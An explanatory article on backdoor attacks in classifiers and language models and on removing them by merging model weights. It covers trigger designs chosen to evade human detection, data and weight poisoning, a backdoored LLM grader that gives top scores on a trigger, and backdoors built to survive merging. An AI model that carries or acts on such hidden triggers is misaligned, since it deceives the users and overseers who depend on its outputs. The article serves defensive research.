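# Merging models to remove backdoors: weight averaging, its limits, and module switching

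## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to merge models?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and the model works normally on all other inputs. Merging models means combining the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of several trained models into one new model. Many people now download trained models from public platforms such as Hugging Face instead of training their own, and nobody strictly checks what contributors upload there. Someone who has downloaded several models for the same job can merge them in the hope of removing a backdoor in one of them. Averaging the weights weakens many backdoors. A later method, module switching, takes each block of weights whole from one model or another.

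An attacker can put a backdoor in a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. The attacker picks a rare, meaningless string, such as "tq", and trains the model to answer "negative" whenever a review contains it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), by Arora, He and colleagues, who first proposed merging as a cure for backdoors, includes a test sentence that calls a film "brilliant" when it hits its mark. If "tq" is inserted in the middle, a backdoored model classifies the sentence as negative. An attacker can also make a model classify negative reviews as positive. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig added "cf" to a review of a "lifeless movie about the most heinous man who ever lived", and the model's confidence that the review was positive rose from 0.10% to 100%.

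In the best-known image example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US road signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector misread 90.3% of the marked stop signs. On clean images it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

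### Poisoned data and poisoned weights

Most attackers in this literature use data poisoning. They take some of the training examples, add the trigger, change the labels to the one they want (the target label) and return the examples to the dataset. A model trained on this data learns to link the trigger to the target label, because the trigger is an easy clue. The share of training examples that the attacker alters is called the poisoning rate, and it can be small. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) reached about 95% success on film reviews with a rate of 1%. The merging experiments mostly use 20% for text. The attacker does not need to own the model, since a victim may train on a public dataset without knowing that someone has tampered with it.

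In weight poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself and hands over the altered version. In a crude example, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their sign detector that fired only when the sticker was present, and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by a constant. After the detector was trained again on Swedish signs, a factor of 20 lowered accuracy on images with the sticker from 61.6% to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.9% to 68.3%.

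Kurita and colleagues designed a subtler attack to survive fine-tuning, in which the victim trains the model further on their own data. They replaced the vector that represents the trigger word inside the model with the average of the vectors for ten words associated with the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. A rare trigger hardly occurs in the victim's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes its vector. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) instead puts the backdoor in the first layers, because fine-tuning tends to remove it from the later ones.

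The two kinds overlap, since attackers who poison weights often train on triggered examples too. They differ in whether the attacker supplies a dataset or a model. This makes little difference to someone who downloads a finished model, because the backdoor is in the weights either way.

### The attacks that recur in the experiments

Five text attacks come up again and again:

- BadNet inserts rare strings ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq", "mb") at random places. It is a text version of the road-sign attack and shares its name.
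- InsertSent, the attack of Dai and Chen, inserts a fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie".
- LWS, short for learnable word substitution, comes from *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021). It swaps words for synonyms, and a learned combination of swaps is the trigger.
- The syntactic attack, also called Hidden-Killer, recasts the whole sentence in a rare grammatical shape. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, turn "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".
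- BITE has many triggers at once. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, work everyday words such as "just", "really" and "even" into training examples that already have the target label, until those words become statistical signs of it. They change no labels.

The later attacks on this list are mainly designed to escape notice. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asked people to pick out those that a machine had altered. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how many altered sentences the readers caught with how many of their accusations were right. Readers scored 72.5 out of 100 on inserted words and 86.8 on inserted sentences, but only 9.9 on the syntactic trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes that trigger as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. This sentence shape covers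 0.01% of the film-review training set, and its rarity matters, because attack success fell from 96.9% to 88.9% when Qi and colleagues used a very common shape instead. These attacks are old by the standards of the field, but *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) still tests on both BadNet and Hidden-Killer.

For images, BadNet means a small patch. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, write the triggered image as

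x′ = m ⊙ δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where x is the original image, δ is the pattern, and the mask m is 1 at the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces what lies under it and leaves the rest alone.

The trigger in *WaNet* (2021) is a slight, smooth warping of the whole picture rather than a patch, which makes it hard for people to notice but easy for networks to detect. *BATT* (2022) uses an everyday transformation such as a rotation, and trains the model so that only one chosen setting, such as a specific angle, activates the backdoor.

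*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) showed that a fixed patch may stop working if its position or appearance at test time differs from training, so flipping or scaling the image can disable it. PhysicalBA, the attack in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), makes the trigger robust to such changes by transforming the poisoned images during training.

### What the defender has to work with

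The defender is a person who has downloaded some models and wants to use one safely. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has at least two models for related tasks, any of which may carry a backdoor, and can read and change every weight. The defender does not know the trigger and has no training data, only 20 to 50 clean examples per class for checking the result. Arora and colleagues don't use even these examples, since plain averaging needs no data. Pawlak and colleagues make the more optimistic assumption that only one of the contributed models is malicious, while the other two groups also merge models that are all backdoored.

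Many older defences are useless in this position because they treat poisoned examples as outliers in the training set and delete them. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), for instance, uses changes in a network's internal neurons to find suspicious keywords and then removes the poisoned examples. As Qi and colleagues point out, victims can inspect the data only when they train the model themselves. A downloaded model comes without its training examples. Even if the defender obtained the dataset, deleting the poisoned examples would not change the trained weights, so the defender would have to train the model again.

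A defender can still filter the inputs, but how well this works depends on how visible the trigger is. A filter called ONION uses a language model to find and delete words whose removal makes a sentence much more fluent. When Qi and colleagues tried it on a film-review classifier, BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 40.3%, but the syntactic attack's fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%, because a fluent paraphrase has no odd word to delete. The remaining option is to change the model, and merging can do this without retraining it.

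### Why weights from different models can be combined

It is not obvious that the average of two working networks should work, but it is plausible if they have the same architecture and were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Models that meet both conditions are called homologous (some papers write "homogeneous"). Because they share an architecture, every weight in one model has a counterpart in the others.

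That alone would not be enough. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained from separate random starts may compute the same function with their units in different orders. Averaging their weights would then blend unrelated units. Starting from the same pretrained model largely avoids this. Fine-tuning is usually short and changes the weights little (Arora and colleagues make three passes over the data, in small steps), so units mostly keep the roles they learned in pretraining.

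What fine-tuning adds is the task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones. With θ₀ for the pretrained weights and θᵢ for those of model i, the task vector is

Δθᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

and Pawlak and colleagues describe merging in general as

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ Δθ_merged

Here Δθ_merged is some combination of the task vectors, and λ is a scaling factor that the person merging the models tunes on held-out data. The plain average of n models, which Arora and colleagues abbreviate as WAG, is

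θ_WAG = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Substituting θᵢ = θ₀ + Δθᵢ gives

θ_WAG = θ₀ + (Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθₙ) / n

So averaging is the general formula with λ = 1 and the mean of the task vectors. The pretrained weights stay the same. Changes that all the models share keep their full size, and these should include much of what the models learned about a common task. A change that only one of the n models made shrinks to 1/n of its size, and a backdoor that only one attacker planted should consist largely of such changes. This is why merging might work as a defence.

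The models must also produce the same kind of output. Arora and colleagues note that a backdoored sentiment classifier must be merged with other sentiment classifiers, and that matching models may be hard to find for unusual tasks.

Fisher merging, TIES and DARE are more elaborate merging rules than plain averaging. Fisher merging averages the models' weights in proportion to their Fisher information, an estimate of how much a model's predictions depend on each weight. TIES drops the small entries of each task vector and, where the vectors would change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the prevailing direction. DARE deletes entries of each task vector at random and scales up the rest to compensate. All three were designed to produce better merged models and were only later used against backdoors.

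### Reading an attack success rate

Researchers evaluate a backdoored or repaired model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. To measure ASR, researchers normally add the trigger to test examples whose true label is not the attacker's target label, then count how many the model assigns to that label. A defender wants high clean accuracy and low ASR.

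Even a model that nobody has attacked has an ASR above zero, because some of its mistakes land on the target label. This ASR is the benign baseline. Arora and colleagues measured it for BERT, a widely used language model, on four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), OLID (offensive posts), AG News (news topics) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question).

| Attack | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
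|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 8.6% | 33.3% | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| InsertSent | 3.8% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Syntactic | 16.8% | 58.3% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| LWS | 21.5% | 50.3% | 1.4% | 14.0% |
| BITE | 41.4% | 30.7% | 3.9% | 35.2% |
| Average | 18.4% | 42.4% | 2.1% | 15.4% |

On film reviews, a model with no backdoor has an average ASR of 18%. This is partly because some attacks change or remove part of the sentence's meaning. BITE's version of the "brilliant" review says the film misses its mark instead of hitting it, so a clean classifier is arguably right to label it negative. The syntactic paraphrase can lose half of the original sentence's content. On OLID, the target label is "not offensive", and a classifier with only about 84% accuracy will give many offensive posts that label whether or not they contain a trigger.

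In one of Arora and colleagues' tests on a language model that follows instructions, the backdoored model had an ASR of 92%, a benign model 15%, and the merged model 18%. Merging therefore reduced the backdoor's effect from 77 percentage points above the benign rate to 3. An ASR of 18% on AG News, where the baseline is about 2%, would mean that the backdoor still worked on a fair number of inputs.

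Baselines can also reflect how researchers built the test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Li and colleagues report a benign baseline of 10.1% for the patch attack. The benign model classifies 98.8% of ordinary images correctly, so it should rarely mistake a patched picture for the target class. The most likely explanation is that the triggered test set included pictures from the target class, which make up a tenth of the photographs, even though the paper describes leaving them out. Whatever the cause, a clean model has an ASR of about 10% on this test.

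## How far does averaging weights weaken a backdoor?

Averaging can leave a backdoor almost intact or remove nearly all of it, depending mostly on how many models are averaged and partly on which ones. Most of the evidence comes from Arora and colleagues' 2024 experiments on text classifiers. Two earlier groups had repaired backdoored networks by combining weights, but both needed clean data.

### Repairs that came before averaging

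Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, worked with image classifiers that had been through separate training runs. The straight average of two such networks may be useless, because their hidden units can be in different orders. But a curved path between them can pass only through networks that work well. Zhao and colleagues used a quadratic Bézier curve:

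φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two models, t runs from 0 to 1, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. At each training step, the defender picks a random t, builds the network at that point on the curve, and adjusts only θ to lower that network's error on clean images. After training, the defender picks one network from the curve to use.

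Both original models were trained on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images carried a trigger in the bottom right corner, and their attack success rates (ASRs) were close to 100%. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the network at t = 0.1 had an ASR of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%, slightly higher than that of either original. With only 50 clean images, its clean accuracy fell to 63%, while its ASR rose only to 2.5%.

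Fine-tuning a backdoored model on the same 2,500 images did almost as well (1.5% ASR and 84% accuracy). The curve had a clearer advantage on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% accuracy, but fine-tuning left the ASR at 63%, while the curve lowered it to 4.3%.

This method is only loosely related to averaging. At t = 0.1, the formula gives the first model a weight of 0.81, θ 0.18 and the second model 0.01. Blending the two backdoored models directly can therefore explain very little of the repair. Most of it must come from θ, which the defender trained on clean images. Zhao and colleagues also had a version for a defender who has only one model. The defender fine-tunes that model on clean data and uses the result as the other end of the curve.

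Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, moved closer to averaging by using models that share a starting point. Their defender has a backdoored BERT classifier and downloads the original pretrained BERT from its publisher, assuming that this copy is clean. For each weight, the defender chooses at random whether to keep the fine-tuned value or go back to the pretrained one:

w_mix = w_pre ⊙ (1 − m) + w_B ⊙ m

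where w_B are the backdoored weights and every entry of m is 0 or 1. In their test on film reviews, the method worked best when it kept about a fifth of the fine-tuned weights. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on 64 clean examples. A further step deals with trigger words. It resets the vectors of the 200 words that moved furthest from their pretrained values in relation to how common they are, since a rare word whose vector has moved a long way is a likely trigger.

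On the SST-2 film reviews, the whole procedure lowered the mean ASR of seven attacks from 100% to 16.6%, and clean accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning on the same 64 examples without mixing left the ASR at 100%. Mixing without fine-tuning also weakened the backdoor, but greatly reduced accuracy.

Backdoors were harder to remove on tasks that compare two sentences. On QNLI, one backdoor triggered by a sentence still had an ASR of 86.0% after the repair. Zhang and colleagues needed 512 clean examples to reduce it to 21.9%, and accuracy fell by about ten points.

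Accuracy falls because pretrained BERT has learned nothing about film reviews. Returning a weight to its pretrained value therefore removes some of what the model learned about the task along with some of the backdoor. Merging with a model that has learned the same task should avoid most of this loss, and the defender may then need no clean data.

### What averaging did to five attacks

Arora and colleagues tested this idea with BERT-base. For each of four datasets (SST-2, OLID, AG News and QNLI), they fine-tuned one benign model and five backdoored ones, each with a different attack (BadNet, InsertSent, the syntactic attack, LWS or BITE). In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data. They then averaged the weights and measured the merged model's ASR separately for each attack.

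Their headline result is an average reduction in ASR of about 75%. Across the four datasets the mean fell from 95.4% to 25.7%, or by 73%. But this is the result of averaging six models. Their SST-2 experiments also show what happens with fewer:

| Attack on SST-2 | No defence | Averaged with one benign model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Benign baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
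| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |
| Mean | 95.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

Averaging a backdoored model with one clean model leaves a model that still produces the attacker's intended output on 35% to 66% of triggered inputs. Relative to the benign baseline, about 43% of the backdoor's effect remains, and averaging six models reduces this to about 6%.

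Clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1% in all of these merges, so a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell from ordinary test results whether the merged model's LWS success rate is 66% or 32%.

The third column of results is perhaps the most useful to the defender, because all five of those models are backdoored, yet their average was much safer than the average of one backdoored model and one benign model. This fits the arithmetic, since averaging two models keeps half of each model's change and averaging five keeps only a fifth. Arora and colleagues conclude that the backdoor becomes a minority pattern as more models join. Adding the benign model as a sixth lowered the mean ASR by only another 2.4 points.

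The comparison changes two things, though, because the five-model average includes more models and more of them are backdoored. The result also depends on the attackers having chosen different triggers. If several of the models had carried the same backdoor, the average would have preserved more of it.

The results on the other datasets are harder to compare because their benign baselines differ so much. Measured by how far the merged model's ASR exceeded the baseline, averaging did worst on QNLI, where the ASR was 26.5% and the baseline 15.4%, a difference of 11 points. OLID had by far the highest mean ASR after averaging six models, at 50.5%, but a benign OLID classifier already gives the attacker's label on 42.4% of the triggered posts, so the backdoors account for only about 8 points. Averaging did best on AG News, where the merged model's ASR of 2.8% was less than a point above the baseline.

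Some individual gaps are larger than these means. On QNLI, InsertSent still had an ASR of 28.9% against a baseline of 11.7%, and LWS had 31.5% against 14.0%. On OLID, InsertSent's ASR stayed 16 points above its baseline.

Arora and colleagues also tested two more elaborate merging rules, Fisher merging and TIES, and both gave results close to those of plain averaging. On SST-2 the mean ASR was 23.1% for plain averaging, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES. The largest difference was on OLID, where TIES reached 47.2% and plain averaging 50.5%.

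### Partners that learned from other data

All six models in these experiments were trained on versions of the same dataset, which someone downloading sentiment classifiers usually can't expect. Arora and colleagues therefore merged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and Amazon product reviews.

| Clean partners | BadNet | InsertSent | Mean of five attacks |
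|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5% | 99.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| Amazon | 78.0% | 23.9% | 55.7% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8% | 30.5% | 48.6% |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8% | 10.5% | 37.7% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 6.2% | 30.9% |
| All three | 13.1% | 5.1% | 25.6% |

Merging with one IMDB model barely weakened the BadNet and InsertSent backdoors. Merging with all three partner models made the result about as safe as the average of five SST-2 models. Clean accuracy fell by only a point or two, to around 91%.

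InsertSent's success rate ranges from 24% to 99% across the first three rows, even though the backdoored model supplies exactly half of the average in each, so the number of models cannot be the whole explanation. Similarity of subject doesn't explain the range either, because the IMDB model was the least effective partner even though IMDB, like SST-2, consists of film reviews. Arora and colleagues don't say why. A possible reason is that the full Yelp and Amazon collections are much larger than IMDB, so those models may have trained for longer and moved further from the pretrained weights. That would fit their separate finding that averaging works less well when the backdoored model has trained for longer than its partner.

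TIES matched plain averaging when all the models shared a dataset but did worse with these partners, so Arora and colleagues settled on plain averaging, the simpler rule.

Arora and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a real defender would do. They downloaded eight sentiment models from Hugging Face, all based on the same BERT but with little information about their training. Some of the models' names suggest training on tweets, and one suggests training on poems. The researchers merged each of the 28 possible pairs with a backdoored SST-2 model. The attack succeeded much less often on the merged models than on the backdoored model alone.

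The merges came closest to the benign baseline on BITE, but BITE also had the smallest gap to close, with the lowest success rate before merging and the highest baseline, at 41%. Still, the test shows that a defender does not need to know the details of a partner's training.

### Lower poisoning rates and poisoned weights

Poisoning fewer examples makes an attack harder to catch in the training data, but the results give only limited evidence that it also makes the backdoor easier to dilute. For LWS on SST-2, cutting the poisoning rate from 20% to 1% lowered the ASR from 97.9% to 81.2% in the undefended model and from 32.0% to 26.8% in the six-model average. For BadNet, the ASR after averaging stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at every rate tested.

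On QNLI, attacks succeeded more often after averaging when the poisoning rate was highest. BadNet's success rate after averaging was about 13.6% at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but 21.3% at 20%. LWS's success rate rose from 16.9% at 10% to 31.5% at 20%. Most of the main experiments are therefore a somewhat harder test of averaging than a cautious attacker would pose.

A defender would not know the poisoning rates, which might differ between models. Arora and colleagues merged the benign model with five backdoored SST-2 models, each available at four rates, and tested 200 of the 1,024 possible combinations at random. The results varied a little but stayed near the benign baseline, most consistently for InsertSent.

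Arora and colleagues also tested the weight-poisoning attack of Kurita and colleagues, which is meant to survive the victim's fine-tuning. The attacker used data from Amazon, IMDB or Yelp, and the victim fine-tuned on SST-2. Averaging the resulting model with the five models backdoored through their training data removed this backdoor too. This is the only weight-poisoning attack in the paper, and Arora and colleagues include weight poisoning in their list of topics that need more work. They also have no theory of how many models a defender should merge.

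### How averaging compares with other defences

Arora and colleagues compared the six-model average with four other defences, two of which work on the training data. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) finds training examples that are probably poisoned and trains the model to unlearn them. Z-Defense looks for phrases that occur suspiciously often with one label and removes every training example that contains them.

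The other two inspect inputs when the model is in use. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. DAN compares the model's internal representation of an input with those of clean examples and rejects inputs that look poisoned. The table gives the mean ASR over the five attacks.

| Defence | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.8% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| ABL | 54.5% | 96.4% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
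| Z-Defense | 39.6% | 57.1% | 40.8% | 35.5% |
| ONION | 81.5% | 88.8% | 57.7% | 88.5% |
| DAN | 29.4% | 27.2% | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| Averaging six models | 23.1% | 50.5% | 2.8% | 26.5% |
| Benign baseline | 18.4% | 42.4% | 2.1% | 15.4% |

Averaging was best on SST-2 and AG News, while DAN was best on OLID and QNLI. DAN's attack success rates on OLID and QNLI are below those of a benign model because DAN refuses suspicious inputs and does not have to classify them correctly. However, DAN has a serious practical problem because, according to Arora and colleagues, its user must know in advance exactly how many of the inputs are poisoned.

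ABL tended to either work completely or fail completely. On SST-2 it lowered BadNet's success rate to 0.0% but left the syntactic attack's at 92.6%. Z-Defense left LWS's success rate above 94% on all four datasets, because LWS swaps words for synonyms and so leaves no phrase that stands out. Averaging had no failures that large. Its worst result relative to the baseline was against LWS on QNLI, where the attack's success rate was 17.5 points higher. This consistency helps a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

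Averaging also had little effect on clean accuracy. Accuracy was 0.6 points below the mean of the undefended models on QNLI and slightly above it on the other three datasets, while ONION lowered accuracy by about two points on SST-2.

The comparison favors averaging in that it used five additional models for the same task, all trained on the same dataset, while the other methods had to repair a single model. But ABL and Z-Defense had access to the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a model does not. For that person, ONION is the most realistic alternative, and averaging easily beat it on every dataset.

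### Larger models and generated text

To check that the results were not peculiar to BERT, Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the last two, which have about seven billion weights each, with LoRA. This method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, beside some of them. The adapters changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another.

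Averaging worked at least as well on Llama2 and Mistral as it had on BERT. On SST-2, the mean ASR over the five attacks was 17.0% for both Llama2 and Mistral, compared with 23.1% for BERT. On QNLI, it was 19.0% for Llama2 and 13.4% for Mistral, compared with 26.5% for BERT. BITE remained the hardest attack to weaken, with an ASR of 32% to 42% across the two models and two datasets. These models were still choosing between two labels, so the results are better evidence about the effect of model size than about chatbots.

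Arora and colleagues ran three further tests on instruction-following models. In each, they averaged a backdoored model from earlier research with a single model they knew to be benign.

| Attack | Backdoored model | Merged model | Benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned instruction tuning | 92% | 18% | 15% |
| Forced target string | 98.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Content injection | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

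In the first attack, a trigger phrase makes the model label a text as positive or harmless when it is not. This is also a classification task, but the model receives it as a written instruction.

The second attack makes the model write a particular harmful string whenever a trigger phrase appears. The backdoored models came from a 2023 competition on detecting hidden behaviour. The merged model produced the string in 2.0% of cases whether it always chose the most probable next word, compared several candidate continuations or sampled at random.

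The third attack trains a model to mention "McDonald's" in its answers. It succeeded only 3.4% of the time before merging, so the fall to 0.2% is not strong evidence that merging weakens the backdoor. Merging did not harm the model's writing. Its answers scored 67.7 for coherence, compared with 67.8 for the benign model and 67.0 for the backdoored one.

For the second attack, Arora and colleagues also ran four ordinary benchmarks, to check that the merged model still performed well on harmless tasks. The backdoored model turned out to be worse than the benign one on all four:

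| Benchmark | Backdoored model | Merged model | Benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 54.9 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 67.4 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 50.0 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 45.3 | 53.0 | 57.0 |

The merged model recovered about half to two thirds of what the backdoored model had lost. But it was worse than the benign model on all four benchmarks and had a slightly higher ASR. A defender who had that benign model would have done better to use it alone. Merging with a known clean model makes sense only if the suspect model can do something that the clean one cannot, and these tests did not include such a case.

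One benign partner was enough here, which is also odd, because merging BERT with one left an ASR of 35% to 66%. The forced string may be a fragile backdoor, because the model has to produce a whole sequence of words correctly and a small disturbance at any point can break it. That does not explain the first attack, where the model only has to pick a label. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why one partner was enough.

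### Tests on language models since 2024

Few researchers have tested averaging on newer language models. The test closest to a real use is in *BadJudge*, where Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grade other models' answers. They poisoned 10% of the training data of a Mistral-7B grader so that it would give the top score, 5 out of 5, to any answer containing "cf". On 80 test prompts, the backdoored grader gave the top score to 93.8% of the answers with the trigger, and the mean score was 4.9.

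They then averaged this grader with a second one, which compares two answers and picks the better. Both models were backdoored. The merged grader gave no answer the top score, and its mean score was 1.62, close to an unpoisoned grader's 1.51. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data left an attack success rate of 6.25%, and adding examples of good grading to the prompt left 75.0%.

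This result is better than simple dilution would suggest, since there were only two models and both had learned to respond to "cf". Perhaps it helped that the responses differed, with one model giving a number and the other choosing between two answers. The merge was also useful in its own right, because developers already average these two kinds of grader to get one model that does both jobs.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, point out that several models for the same task may be hard to find. Their defender instead fine-tunes the pretrained model on about 10% of the training data, which must be clean, and merges the result with the suspect model by spherical interpolation. This method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, whereas averaging follows a straight line. The defender also adds dictionary definitions of each prompt's main words to the prompt, to draw the model's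 attention away from the trigger.

Most of the protection came from merging. One of the attacks tested fires only when several trigger words all appear, in different parts of the prompt. When the task was labelling emotions in tweets, this attack succeeded every time against undefended versions of Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, each with seven billion weights. Merging alone cut its success rate to 12.9% on Llama-2 and 1.8% on DeepSeek-R1. With the definitions alone, the rate on Llama-2 was 98.2%.

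Chen and colleagues also compared merging rules on conversations with Llama-2, apparently with the definitions in place. One attack, which spreads its trigger over several turns, succeeded 38.0% of the time without a defence. A straight-line combination of the weights lowered this to 10.5% and spherical interpolation to 17.0%, but TIES only to 36.5%. For two other attacks on the same model, the straight-line combination lowered success rates from 31.5% and 43.0% to zero.

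Merging alone did not always work on conversations. In one example, the merged model refused to explain how to buy cocaine but still listed the easiest cars to steal. It refused the second request too once the prompt defined "car" and "steal".

Both studies are encouraging, but they merge only two models, and in *Lethe* the defender has trained one of them on clean data. Neither tests the case where someone has downloaded several chat models and trusts none of them. The results can also be much worse when the attacker expects merging. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor designed for merging had an ASR above 87% after averaging two or three models.

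Researchers who propose new defences often leave averaging out of their comparisons. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for backdoored adapters on Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B, against attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. It compared its new method with fine-tuning, pruning and a method that trains the model's layers to behave consistently on clean data, but not with merging. On Llama-3 the mean ASR was 76.8% without a defence, between 74% and 81% with the three older methods, and 39.0% with the new one. These attacks would be a hard and useful test for averaging.

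## Why does averaging leave part of a backdoor in place?

Averaging weakens a backdoor but doesn't remove it. In an average of n models, each model's task vector shrinks to 1/n of its size, so a six-model average contains a sixth of the changes that one attacker made. The attack still works if that sixth is enough to change the model's answer.

### Why an attack can fail suddenly

A made-up example shows how this works. A classifier gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. Suppose that "positive" leads "negative" by 3 points on some film review, and that the trigger adds 8 points to "negative". The backdoored model then answers "negative". Now average it with clean models that ignore the trigger and otherwise score the review in the same way. If scores change in proportion to the weights, the trigger adds 8/n points:

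| Models averaged | Points the trigger adds | Lead of the correct label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | negative |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | negative |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 | positive |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3 | positive |

The second model halves the trigger's effect, yet the attack still works. The third removes only another 1.3 points, and the attack fails.

Real reviews have different leads, and the ASR is roughly the share of triggered reviews whose lead is smaller than what the trigger adds. The ASR drops sharply at a certain number of models if most leads are similar, and falls gradually if they vary widely.

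Both patterns appeared when Li and colleagues averaged two or three backdoored RoBERTa-large models, each with a different attack, and tested the result on SST-2 film reviews. The ranges cover the different combinations of models.

| Attack | Average of two | Average of three | Benign baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 56.3–74.0% | 5.9–10.8% | 4.1% |
| InsertSent | 7.4–15.1% | 2.7–3.4% | 2.2% |
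| LWS | 43.3–60.5% | 21.6–30.9% | 12.8% |
| Syntactic | 28.5–41.7% | 19.1–20.3% | 16.5% |

Adding a third model reduced BadNet's share of the average only from a half to a third, but its success rate fell by more than 80%. InsertSent was already weak in the two-model averages, like a trigger that adds 5 points instead of 8 in the example. LWS's success rate fell more gradually and was still well above its baseline with three models.

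The example makes the simplifying assumption that a network's scores change in proportion to its weights, which may not be true of a deep network. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) provides some support for this assumption, reporting that in certain cases the internal features of a model with blended weights closely match the same blend of the original models' features.

Citing earlier research, Tong and colleagues describe a similar gradual change inside the network. When the backdoored model has a large share of the merge, the representations of inputs form a tight cluster that controls the merged model's decision. As that share shrinks, the representations spread out. If just one of the two models is backdoored, the merge is fully benign only when that model's share is zero.

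### Longer training and shared backdoors

Averaging n models keeps 1/n of each task vector, but the vectors can differ in length. A model that trains for longer usually moves further from the pretrained weights, so when two models are averaged, half of its task vector is a larger change than half of the other model's.

Arora and colleagues tested this by training benign and backdoored models for three, six or nine passes over the data and merging them in pairs. The merged model had the highest ASR, 67.3%, when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes and the benign one for three. The other combinations had much lower ASRs. In the worked example, if longer training raised the trigger's effect from 8 points to 12, the defender would need five models instead of three.

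They then merged six models with mixed training lengths, testing 200 of the 729 possible combinations, and the ASR stayed near the benign baseline. They conclude that averaging works regardless of training length. That is reasonable for six models, because even a trigger worth 12 points would add only 2 after averaging. The result doesn't help someone who has found only one other model to merge with and usually can't tell how long either model was trained.

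Collusion, where several of the models carry the same backdoor, is a more serious problem. If k of the n models share a backdoor, the average keeps about k/n of its effect instead of 1/n. With two copies each of models A and B, the extra copies make no difference at all:

(A + A + B + B) / 4 = (A + B) / 2

Li and colleagues tested this case on SST-2 with three pairs of attacks. Averaging four models gave exactly the same ASRs as averaging two, such as 56.3% for BadNet and 7.4% for InsertSent. Averaging four models with unrelated backdoors should have given much lower ASRs, since averaging just three such models brought BadNet close to its baseline.

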